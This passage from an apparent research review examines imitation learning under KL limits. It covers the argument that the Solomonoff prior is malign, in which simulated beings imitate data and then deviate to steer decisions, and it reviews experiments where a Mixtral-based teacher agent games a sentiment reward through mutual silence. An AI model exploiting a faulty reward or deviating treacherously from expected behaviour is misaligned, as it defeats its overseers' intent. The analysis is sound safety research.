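Mark Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that a very simple program can simulate a universe with orderly laws, in which beings with preferences eventually appear and gradually extend their influence. To make predictions, the program must also specify which part of the universe to read as output. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, this might be one cell, sampled at regular intervals.

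Suppose the beings work out that someone elsewhere may be using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could make their universe's output match the data that person is trying to predict. Their universe would then gain weight as a hypothesis, and at a well-chosen moment they could change the output to influence the decision. In the office imitator's case, such a hypothesis would predict the clerk's letters perfectly for years and then predict an action that serves the beings' plans.

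The exception wouldn't need a new event, because the beings could choose an ordinary Tuesday. The code wouldn't have to describe the date or the goal. Once the imitator has replaced the clerk, the clerk's actions can no longer refute the hypothesis.

Cohen and Hutter agree that such hypotheses exist but argue that they have very little weight, because the beings would have to pick out exactly this data from everything they could have imitated, which takes a great many bits to specify. Christiano answers that the beings would concentrate on important data that they could exploit. Cohen and Hutter respond that a program could sample directly from important and exploitable systems, which they think is much simpler than simulating beings who do the sampling.

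Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose it takes 200 bits to pick out the clerk's desk from every possible source of data, but only 40 to pick it out from the important ones. If it takes 100 bits to describe a universe and its inhabitants' decision to aim at important sources, the hypothesis that uses them takes 140 bits in total, 60 fewer than the straightforward description. But if a program can define "important" directly in 50 bits, it takes only 90 in total, and the hypothesis with inhabitants has only $2^{-50}$ of the program's weight. A defender of Christiano could reply that "important" is hard to define in code, whereas intelligent beings can work out what it means. The order of the three hypotheses therefore depends on numbers that nobody knows.

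Michael Cohen disputed the argument in 2021 in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, and Christiano replied beneath it with a more concrete story. In his story, a civilisation discovers that its physics corresponds to a tiny Turing machine, a very basic model of a computer. It spends a small share of its resources on influencing whoever might be running that machine. Even if the probability that it decides to try is only 1 per cent, this lowers the weight of the hypothesis by just 7 bits. The civilisation then writes its message in as many conspicuous ways as it can, for example with giant structures or extreme physics experiments.

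Cohen objected that the beings can't know which part of their universe anybody reads. In his example, the machine has 80 output instructions, each with three equally likely settings, and nothing the beings observe depends on those settings. The beings therefore face $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which no amount of intelligence can reduce. Christiano replied that the beings can send their message through many channels at once and ignore those they can't control. He also thought a rule for reading a universe was far more likely to pick up a message designed to stand out than the data from one ordinary camera on Earth.

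The reply about many channels seems to weaken Cohen's objection considerably, since the beings don't need to find the one correct channel. It doesn't settle whether conspicuous messages are easier for a short program to find, and the two men didn't agree on that.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a later essay, raises a difficulty about computation. No program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can at best simulate people who use an approximation of it. Practical approximations will probably favour fast programs, because a program that simulates galaxies before making a prediction takes too long to run. The beings' own universe is a slow program of this kind, so the people they can simulate would give it little weight. The beings also can't simulate those people fast enough to predict their actions, because the simulation would have to contain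 a copy of the beings' own universe, and that copy would always run more slowly than the original.

A commenter replied that influence doesn't require a complete simulation, since one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without simulating the whole government. The commenter also said that not all prediction methods favour fast computation, since physicists use theories that take very long to compute. The essay's author answered that small approximation errors can change the whole result when a system contains a model of itself, so a good approximation may not behave like the ideal.

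Nobody has settled this question for the ideal universal prior. The answer may depend on the programming language, since changing the language could shift the weights enough to reverse the order of the hypotheses in the invented example. The risk seems much smaller for an imitator that runs on a physical computer. Such an imitator can't simulate a universe for billions of years to predict a clerk's next letter, so any realistic time limit would exclude hypotheses that require this long before it excluded silence, a misplaced habit or a modest amount of planning.

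## What language models do with behaviour absent from their data

Nobody can run an imitator with the universal prior, so experiments have to use trained neural networks, which may give probability to unseen behaviour for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral, a language model that Mistral AI released in December 2023. They tested whether reinforcement learning under a KL limit would produce a model that regularly showed some simple behaviour to which Mixtral gave nonzero probability.

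### A teacher rewarded for the student's mood

The task was a written conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and an agent in training wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, DistilBERT, a small separate model, scored how positive the wording was from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. A good teacher probably has cheerful students, but the agent could also raise the score in other ways.

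Mixtral was also the imitator in the KL limit. The agent started from Mixtral's probabilities for the teacher's next token and learned to adjust them. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty on divergence at every token, but couldn't find a strength that worked. A weaker penalty had little effect once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything.

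They therefore gave the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. At each token, the agent chose what share of the remaining budget to use, and the software mixed the agent's probabilities with Mixtral's until the divergence matched that choice. The budget started at zero and rose to its full size over the first half of training.

They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10. One of the four earned much less reward than the others, and they discarded it as insufficiently optimised. That is reasonable if the question is what a well-optimised agent does. But the results then come from six agents, and they leave out the one agent in four under the tighter limit that largely failed to exploit the reward in the training time it had.

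### Mutual silence

The agents learned to send empty messages so that the student would send empty replies. DistilBERT gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, and the agent's total reward is the sum over all replies, so many empty replies can score more than a few cheerful ones. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and an empty one takes 8. A conversation of 256 tokens then has room for six ordinary exchanges, for at most 6 points, or 32 empty ones, for 16 points.

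With a budget of 20 nats, the agent could reliably produce silence. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more exchanges. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or force the student's replies to stay empty, but it used almost all of it moving towards silence and partly succeeded.

Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several blank replies, Mixtral itself gave another blank a high probability, so continuing the pattern used little of the budget. Similarly, in the invented example of the clerk's deleted files, nearly all the divergence came in the first four deletions.

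Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens without changing the total budget. This halved the average divergence allowed per token but did not make the teacher behave more normally. Blank replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats, and they became more frequent with 20 nats because a larger part of the conversation came after the switch.

Finally, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, to compare pairs of transcripts.

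| Pair | Judged "better" | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | base model, 88.7% | base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but few people would dispute that a teacher who ignores the student is worse than one who answers.

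### One conversation in 22,000

These results show that an agent can behave very strangely while staying close to Mixtral. According to the theory, such an agent is also far from the humans whose text Mixtral learned to predict, but here Cohen and colleagues rely on a guess. If a policy always does something and diverges from the imitator by at most 10 nats, the imitator must give that behaviour a probability of at least $e^{-10}$, or 1 in 22,026. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent diverges from the humans by more than 10 nats, even though it diverges from Mixtral by no more than that.

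The guess sounds reasonable, but the figure of 1 in 22,026 applies only to something the agent always does, and with 10 nats the agents managed silence only part of the time. Suppose a behaviour has probability $q$ under the agent's policy and $b$ under the imitator. Then the divergence between the two is at least

$$q\ln\frac{q}{b}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-b}.$$

If nine in ten of the agent's conversations were silent, a divergence of 10 nats would imply only that Mixtral gives silent conversations a probability of at least 1 in 96,000. If half were silent, the bound would be about 1 in 2 billion. At 20 nats the agent was reliably silent, but the bound is then about 1 in $e^{20}$, or 1 in 485 million, and it is much harder to be confident that human conversations are silent less often than that.

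The relevant humans are also the people who wrote Mixtral's training text, and not all of them were recording conversations. Web pages include worksheets and script templates in which a speaker's name precedes a blank for a pupil to fill in. If such pages are common enough among texts that begin like the one in the experiment, Mixtral's probability for blank replies could be about right, and the behaviour wouldn't be absent from its data. This is speculation, but Cohen and colleagues didn't measure how often blank replies occur in human text. Someone could count them in training data that a model's developers have published.

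If Mixtral does give silence too much probability, the reason may be the Bayesian one, that no amount of text could show what teachers never do, or it may be that its training was imperfect. An agent could exploit the excess in either case, but better training would remove it only in the second.

### What the experiment left untested

Theorem 1 relies on near-optimal policies being simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues say that silence was probably the best strategy for their reward, but that it would have been simple whatever the reward was. They therefore don't claim to have confirmed that being optimal makes a policy simple. Testing this would mean choosing a reward that only a complicated plan could maximise, and checking whether the imitator gives that plan more probability than its complexity would suggest.

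The experiment didn't involve a novel situation either. Conversations between teachers and students are common in language models' training data, and the agent changed its behaviour without an unprecedented event to trigger the change.

The agent's design may explain part of the result. Its only trained parts were a small network that estimated future reward and a single layer that took Mixtral's internal activations as input and adjusted the next-token probabilities. A layer like this can easily learn to make blank lines more likely, but it would probably have trouble learning a subtle teaching style that delights students. The experiment shows that steady silence was possible within 20 nats, which depends on Mixtral and not on the agent, but it can't show that an imitator's leftover probability leads every agent to simple behaviour.

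When Cohen and colleagues published the paper in 2025, they still described the formal results in the abstract as only "plausibly relevant in practice" and current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on a newer model. With a stronger base model and a stronger agent, researchers could test the missing step.

### Translations with no words

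Silence had already appeared in research on machine translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) looked for the most probable translation of each sentence under a neural network. Translation programs normally use beam search, which keeps only a few promising partial translations at each step, because a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces allows more possible outputs of 20 pieces than there are atoms in the observable universe. Stahlberg and Byrne found an exact method, which works because adding a word can only lower a translation's probability. Once a partial translation is less probable than the best complete one found so far, the program can discard it and all its continuations.

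They applied this to 2,169 English sentences and a network that translated into German. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8 per cent of the sentences, including almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. With a larger network, it was empty for 25.8 per cent. Beam search with ten partial translations never returned an empty translation, because it missed the most probable output more than half the time. Beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, while the exact method scored 2.1.

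The empty translation can be the most probable single output and still be very unlikely, because it only has to be more probable than each of the many acceptable translations. The same is true of permanent silence compared with human replies.

Stahlberg and Byrne treated this as an error in the network. When they ruled out translations less than a quarter as long as the original sentence, the most probable of the rest were often only slightly over that limit, which suggested a general bias towards short output. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (*MAP's not dead yet*, 2023) pointed out that even a perfect model would have the same problem if its data contained a little noise.

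Suppose a small fraction of training examples are replaced by one of ten bad outputs, such as an empty text. If a short sentence has 20 equally good translations, a bad output becomes the most probable only when more than a third of the examples are replaced. If a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, replacing a fraction of about $8\times10^{-30}$ is enough. With one bad example in a trillion, sampling from a model that matched the data perfectly would produce a bad abstract about once in a trillion tries, but searching for the most probable abstract would return a bad one every time.

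A policy under a KL limit falls between these cases. It would have to diverge from the perfect model by about 30 nats to produce the same bad output every time, because the ten bad outputs share a probability of one in a trillion. Producing one particular good abstract every time would take 69 nats. A reward that mistakenly favours bad abstracts could therefore be effective even when bad outputs are far too rare for anyone to notice in samples.

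Yoshida and colleagues also ran an exact search on LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and found that its most probable response was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 instructions. The figure fell to 16 per cent for Alpaca and 7.7 per cent for Guanaco, two versions that other developers had trained further on examples of instructions with full answers. The instructions that still had an empty response as the most probable one were mostly open-ended requests with many possible good answers, and the further training had never included an empty answer.

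This is closer to the case of the clerk, since additional demonstrations reduced an unwanted behaviour without removing it. But both models began as LLaMA-7B, which had learned from all kinds of ordinary text, and some of that text probably stops where an answer should be. The finding therefore shows that a behaviour can keep some probability when the latest demonstrations exclude it, but not that a model gives probability to something no human text contains.

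For translation, the only problem was empty output. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the output length at up to 12 tokens, the most probable translations were nearly always fluent as long as the length allowed a complete sentence. A developer could therefore deal with the problem by excluding empty translations. The general language models had more kinds of bad output, such as repeating the prompt, and a developer can exclude only the kinds someone has already found.

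### Garbled sentences

Noise with a lot of variety has the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of a spelling mistake. Almost every sample contains mistakes, yet the most probable story has none, because there are so many ways to misspell it. The chance of a story without mistakes is about 1 in 38,000. (The paper gives $10^{-100}$, which is the chance that every word is misspelt.)

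LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, found that networks themselves add something like this noise. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a GPT-2 network (an early OpenAI design) on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as a language whose true probabilities they knew. They then trained new networks on a million sentences from this language and compared the probabilities these networks gave to 500,000 other sentences with the true ones.

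The new networks gave these other sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer ones. One network gave the sentences in the training set almost exactly the right probabilities after about five passes through the data. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error on new sentences, but the improvement eventually levelled off.

To find out where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues garbled each sentence by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens up to 30 times. The network gave too much probability to the heavily garbled versions and to random strings.

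The Mixtral experiment lacked this kind of direct comparison, which shows a network giving too much probability to output its source would almost never produce. The error persisted with thirty times as much data. However, the excess probability went to a different kind of output from the one Theorem 1 predicts. A heavily garbled sentence is complicated, and no short rule produces it. A policy that always wrote one particular garbled sentence would need a very large KL budget, as it would for a particular string of random tokens, but an agent rewarded for any garbled text might need a much smaller one.

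LeBrun and colleagues caution that their artificial language probably has less structure than a real one. The networks in these studies are tiny by 2026 standards, so the percentages don't describe current models. The reasons behind them may still apply, because an open-ended request still has far more valid answers than there are ways to stay silent.

### False birthdays

Work from 2025 and 2026 approaches unseen output through hallucination, in which a language model produces plausible but false statements. The basic argument comes from Kalai and Vempala (2023). *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* calls a model calibrated if, among all statements to which the model gives the same probability, the average frequency in the source of its training text equals that probability.

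Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 20 per cent of further birthday statements from the same source will be new. A calibrated model must leave about 20 per cent of its probability for statements it hasn't seen. But nothing in the data indicates when a new person was born, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of that 20 per cent goes to false statements.

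Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a more general bound by comparing the writing of true statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. One can turn any language model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. The test for the classifier consists half of valid statements from the source and half of errors picked at random. Then

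$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,$$

where the error rate is the model's total probability on false statements. The term $\delta$ measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the model's total probability for the statements it accepts and the source's total probability for the same statements.

Each error that the classifier accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so the share of errors it accepts is smaller than the probability the model gives them. Among the statements it rejects, the source's total probability is at most $\delta$ more than the model's. The model's probability on these statements is divided between errors, which count towards the error rate, and valid statements, which together have at most $|V|/|E|$. Adding the limits on accepted errors and rejected valid statements proves the bound, with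 a factor of 2 because errors and valid statements each make up half of the test.

For a single person the training text never mentions, one date is true and 364 are false. A model that assigns every date the same probability gives each 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, which is wrong for the true date and right for the others, and its misclassification rate is one half. The calibration term is zero. The lower bound on the share of the model's answers that are wrong is therefore 99.725 per cent, and the actual share is 99.726 per cent.

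A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats true statements from its training text. Both are badly calibrated, because the source contains many other statements. The bound therefore applies to models trained to predict the source well, as base models are.

Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", so a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right still raises the expected score. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Training a model to do well on such tests rewards it for guessing from the invented dates to which the base model gave some probability. This resembles the exploitation that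 Cohen and colleagues describe, with the test score as the faulty reward.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reduce the argument to whether a model "innovates", meaning that it gives any probability to statements outside its training text. They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the data. If at most one unseen statement in a million is true, then each has at most a one in a million chance of being true, so a model that innovates almost certainly gives some probability to a false one. Their stronger result implies at least a 99 per cent chance that 99.99 per cent or more of the probability the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones.

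This holds for a training text of any size. More data may reduce the probability a model gives to unseen statements, but almost all of what remains still goes to false ones.

Das and Srivastava also ran a small experiment in which the second assumption probably fails. They trained very simple models, which predict each word from the one to six words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. They and four language models then judged whether each generated text could be a review. Models that produced more new text also produced more text that the judges rejected, and the two rates stayed close together. They say it is unclear whether this would hold for modern language models, which generalise far better.

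### How far the parallel with unseen actions goes

This framework defines truth only relative to the source of the text. A fact is anything the source could produce, and a hallucination is anything it never would. If we replace the source's statements with a demonstrator's actions, a hallucination becomes an action the demonstrator would never take.

The reasoning is also similar, because in both cases the predictor can't tell which unseen things the source would produce. Das and Srivastava conclude that only a model that never innovates can avoid hallucination entirely. The equivalent for an imitator of the clerk is to consider so few hypotheses that it can't predict him leaving a flooded building.

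The two theories differ most in how they treat what is absent from the data. Das and Srivastava assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, while the universal prior gives some unseen actions vastly more weight than others. Das and Srivastava can relax their assumption to let unseen statements differ from the average by a limited factor, but their bounds weaken as that factor grows, and under the universal prior it could be enormous.

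How a model spreads probability over unseen strings affects what a policy under a KL limit can exploit. There are about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. If a model spreads a fifth of its probability evenly over them, a policy that always produces one particular string has a KL divergence from the model of about 209 nats. A policy that produces a random unseen string every time has a divergence of only 1.6 nats. So if the model gives all unseen statements equal probability, a policy can easily exploit a faulty reward for false statements in general, but not a reward for one particular falsehood. Under the universal prior, even a single course of action can have a small divergence if it has a short description.

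The probabilities also differ in size. If a model hallucinates about a fifth of birthdays, anyone who samples from it will notice. The weight in Theorem 1 may be one in a billion or far less, so it matters mainly when some process selects for the actions that receive it.

The calibration argument applies to typical output from the same source as the training text. If the text eventually covered everything the source produces, the missing probability and the bound would both fall to zero. We can learn little from this argument, or from Laplace's rule, about a clerk's first flood, because a flood isn't a typical draw from a thousand ordinary days.

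Birthdays are also unusually hard to predict, because no pattern connects a person to a date. Human behaviour in emergencies follows many patterns, so an imitator trained on accounts of thousands of floods should be able to give most absurd reactions much less probability than a model must give to wrong birthdays. We therefore can't infer from the calibration argument how much weight an imitator gives to actions no human has taken.

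A language model that doesn't know someone's birthday can say so, and this is almost always harmless. An imitator doing the clerk's job during a flood may have no neutral option, because leaving the letters unanswered is one of the actions it is unsure about.

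## How trained networks depart from the Bayesian ideal in unfamiliar situations

A Bayesian imitator with a broad prior is confident only where it has seen the demonstrator act, and the argument of Cohen and colleagues depends on its uncertainty elsewhere. Training a neural network, by contrast, adjusts the network's parameters until its predictions fit the demonstrations, without calculating how uncertain it should be in other situations.

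### A method whose doubt grows with distance

A Gaussian process is a Bayesian method for learning a function from examples, and its uncertainty is easy to calculate. Under its prior, the function probably has similar values at nearby inputs. A formula called the kernel sets how quickly this similarity fades with distance.

Suppose an operator sets a valve according to the water level. Before any demonstration, the imitator expects a setting of 0 at every level, with a variance of 1. With a standard kernel and a length scale of one metre, the correlation between the settings at two levels $d$ metres apart is $e^{-d^2/2}$. After the imitator sees the operator choose exactly 0 at one level, its variance at a level $d$ metres away is $1-e^{-d^2}$.

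| Distance from the demonstration | Variance | Chance of a setting more than 1 unit from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.01 | about 1 in 10²³ |
| 1 m | 0.63 | 21% |
| 2 m | 0.98 | 31% |
| no demonstration at all | 1 | 32% |

Two metres from the demonstrated level, the imitator has learned almost nothing, and its prediction has returned to the prior. The table would stay the same if the operator chose 0 another thousand times at the demonstrated level, much as a thousand letters on ordinary days did not show what the clerk would do in a flood.

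This Gaussian process prior favours smooth functions, whereas the universal prior favours short programs. It therefore gives no special weight to silence or the pursuit of a simple goal. But like the universal prior, it gives substantial weight to untried actions in unfamiliar conditions, which is the property that matters most for the argument.

### Neural policies that are too certain

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared Gaussian processes with neural networks as imitators of experts at simulated robot tasks, then used each imitator as the reference for a KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

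Their neural imitators output an average action and a variance for each state of the robot. They trained these networks by the usual method, maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the demonstrated actions most probable. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the network's variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them, so its predictions were most confident where it had the least evidence.

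This makes the KL penalty very large. Suppose the policy in training has an average action 0.5 units from the reference's average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its divergence from the reference is 1.9 nats if the reference has a standard deviation of 1, 12.5 nats if it is 0.1, and about 1,300 nats if it is 0.01. The gradient, which the training algorithm uses to change the policy, also grows in proportion to one over the reference's variance.

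To test whether the variance caused the problem, Rudner and colleagues took a reference whose average actions achieved 60 per cent of the best possible performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 everywhere. As the variance fell, the penalties and gradients grew very large, and the trained policies got worse. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

They then replaced the neural reference with a Gaussian process. The tasks were three in which a simulated body learns to move, with 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, and two in which the hand opens a door or rotates a pen, with 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each. The new method beat all the earlier methods they tried on the movement tasks, and matched or beat them on the hand tasks. It opened the door in 90 per cent of attempts after 100,000 interactions, while AWAC, the best previous method, needed four times as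 many. (The paper prints a plus sign in the formula for the Gaussian process's variance where the standard formula has a minus. With a plus, watching a demonstration would make the imitator less certain.)

A Gaussian process might have helped only because it guessed better average actions. To test this, one experiment used the same average actions for every reference in the door task and varied only how the variance was computed. Those average actions succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on their own. With the Gaussian process's variance, the trained policy succeeded nearly every time. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles of several separately trained networks, it succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 didn't solve the problem, because the reference still pulled the policy towards poor guesses in unfamiliar states. On one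 movement task with all 15 demonstrations, however, ensembles also beat the previous best methods.

In unfamiliar states, these networks gave too little weight to actions the expert had not taken, which is the opposite of the failure that Cohen and colleagues describe. When such a network is the reference, the penalty does hold the trained policy close to it, but the network's prediction in those states is an arbitrary guess. If it predicts that the clerk will go on answering letters during a flood, the penalty keeps the policy answering letters too.

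The repair could also make the policy less safe. A Gaussian process improves training because it relaxes the penalty in situations away from the demonstrations, which lets the policy explore. In the hand tasks, the reward was for completing the task, so exploration improved the policy's behaviour. With a faulty reward, the same freedom would let the policy exploit the fault in those situations, which are the ones that concern Cohen and colleagues.

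The Gaussian process in this setup still limits the policy more than Theorem 1 would suggest, because it learns only from the original demonstrations and not from what the trained policy has done since. A departure that adds 1.9 nats to the penalty at one step therefore adds 1.9 nats at each similar step, or nearly 390 over 200 steps. With a Bayes mixture, the penalty would level off, much as it did with the blank replies in the Mixtral experiment.

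The repair is also hard to extend to language models. With 15,000 data points, a round of training took about 47 seconds with the Gaussian process and 12 with a neural network. Rudner and colleagues cite work that scales exact Gaussian processes to just over a million points, but language models train on trillions of tokens.

### Falling back on the average

Other networks become less certain in unfamiliar conditions. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's predictions often move towards one constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction that ignores the input, which for a classifier is how often each label occurs in the training data.

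They tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. For each set of unfamiliar inputs, they trained a small separate model to distinguish those inputs from the training data, and used its success as a measure of unfamiliarity. The more unfamiliar the inputs, the closer the network's predictions came to the constant. Exceptions included inputs designed to fool the network.

The researchers traced the effect to the later layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming signal by a matrix of weights and usually adds fixed numbers called biases. Training shapes the weights to respond to patterns in the training data, so an unfamiliar input produces a weaker signal, which shrinks further at each layer. Eventually the biases mostly determine the output. In two small image classifiers, the output with no signal was close to the best constant prediction.

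Suppose the clerk answered 970 of his 1,000 messages, forwarded 29 to a supervisor and discarded one as junk. If a network fell back fully on this average when the flood alarm sounded, it would give these actions probabilities of 97, 2.9 and 0.1 per cent. It would give almost no probability to walking out or deleting the archive, because neither is in the record.

This can still be dangerous, because an action that is harmless in its usual place may be harmful elsewhere. If the clerk discarded a tenth of his messages as junk, the network would give discarding an evacuation order a one in ten chance. A policy with a faulty reward for discarding could then discard such orders with a divergence of only 2.3 nats per message. The universal prior also gives weight to misplaced habits, but it does so because it gives more weight to short rules.

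The same tendency would reduce variety among simulated people. If a network imitating a thousand clerks falls back on the average for each of them during a flood, it predicts the same mix of actions for a cautious clerk as for a reckless one. A network with collapsing variance could also lose variety by becoming too sure of what each clerk would do. Both predictions are inferences from experiments with images and robots, which didn't measure the variety of human behaviour.

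The two sets of experiments gave different results on variance. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict an average and a variance by maximum likelihood, as Rudner and colleagues did, but their networks predicted larger variances on less familiar inputs. The difference may come from the size of the inputs, since Kang and colleagues limit their hypothesis to high-dimensional inputs such as images, which have thousands of numbers each, while the state in the door task has 39. It may also come from the data, which was much less varied in the robot experiments. Neither group tested these explanations, and Kang and colleagues left imitation learning to later work.

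A network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on what it learned to predict. Kang and colleagues let image classifiers either name one of ten classes or abstain, with 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Guessing without looking at the image scores −3.5 points on average, so a network that had learned to predict the points abstained more often as the images got noisier. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

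Language models behave somewhat similarly. According to *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its later training. If those answers are "I don't know", the model can learn to give that answer too. This suggests that the model's default is more specific than the overall average, and that a developer can partly choose it.

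### Whether training prefers simple functions

Theorem 1 requires that simple continuations keep a guaranteed share of the weight. There is good evidence that networks favour simple functions, but it doesn't establish that guarantee.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ such functions (about $3\times10^{38}$). They gave a network random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. How often each function appeared gives a prior over functions before any training. They measured each function's complexity by how well a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs, since nobody can compute $K$ itself.

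Any one simple function came up far more often than any one complicated function. The probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, with the compression measure in place of $K$, much as under the universal prior. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$, which nearly cancelled this fall, so the network was about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity.

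Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $1.8\times10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and picking one of these at random does no better than chance on the test half. The trained networks did much better than chance when the true function was simple. When the researchers weakened the networks' bias toward simplicity by starting from larger random parameters, the networks did worse on simple functions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the bias and saw the effect.

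They also predicted what training would find by multiplying their prior by the chance that a function of each complexity would fit the training data, as Bayes' rule requires. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that 1,000 trained networks had learned. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), an earlier paper with some of the same authors, reported that ordinary training found each function with a probability that correlated closely with the function's Bayesian posterior probability. There were smaller differences, which depended on the details of training.

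Micah Goldblum and co-authors argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that this preference suits real problems, which share a great deal of structure that networks' built-in preferences match. That would explain why networks predict well, but it would also mean that a developer can't easily remove the preference without making the imitator worse.

Theorem 1 needs a lower limit on prior probability, which the universal prior provides for every program in its class. The formula that Mingard and colleagues use for the prior gives only an upper limit on a function's probability. It rules out a high probability for a complicated function, but a particular simple function may still have a very low one.

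A Bayes mixture averages over all the functions that fit the data, while one training run produces a single network. Suppose 99 per cent of the posterior weight is on "the clerk always answers" and 1 per cent on "he answers until the flood alarm sounds". The mixture gives a walkout at the first alarm a 1 per cent chance. If training instead picks one function with probability equal to its weight, about 99 networks in 100 will give the walkout no probability, so a policy under a KL limit could not exploit it. But about one developer in a hundred would get a network that predicts the walkout with certainty, and tests on ordinary letters would not identify that network.

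Averaging many networks should then restore the mixture. But the ensembles of Rudner and colleagues did not fully prevent the collapse in variance, which suggests that separately trained networks can agree too closely in unfamiliar states.

In the preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns in two standard image datasets, but the systems were too big for the full Bayesian calculation. They thought models such as GPT-4 probably depend on much more than a bias toward simplicity, and didn't know whether the link with Solomonoff's theory was "superficial or profound".

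### Averaging within a single document

A language model may also act like a Bayesian in another sense, by inferring from the text so far what kind of source wrote it. Suppose each training document comes from a source drawn at random from some population. The predictor with the lowest average loss is then a Bayes mixture over the sources, in which each source's prior weight is its frequency in the population. One network with fixed parameters can therefore average over many hypotheses about the clerk, if it has learned from many clerks' records.

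In this case, the training data determine the prior. If one clerk in fifty in the data walks out at the first flood alarm, the ideal network gives a walkout about a 2 per cent chance. Its prior matches the universal prior only if the sources of the data are distributed that way. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and co-authors tried to meet this condition by training networks on the output of random programs, and concluded that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from such data. But *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) points out that their transformers (the type of network behind current language models) were often the best predictors at the lengths they had trained on and often the worst on longer sequences. The way these networks encoded positions may be the cause, since their training included no positions beyond 256.

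Transformers can represent the kind of uncertainty a Bayesian predictor would have. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) shows how to build one that approximates a Gaussian process's mean and variance from examples in its input. The experiments had mixed results on whether training produces such a network.

When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's current prediction must equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by their probabilities. For example, after the worker replies once, the two-hypothesis imitator gives another reply a probability of 0.76. This rises to 0.81 if the worker replies again and falls to 0.61 if the worker forwards the message instead. Weighting these by 0.76 and 0.24 gives 0.76 again. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether language models meet this requirement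 in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* In their experiments, the models violated it, and their uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that the models' learning from context isn't Bayesian.

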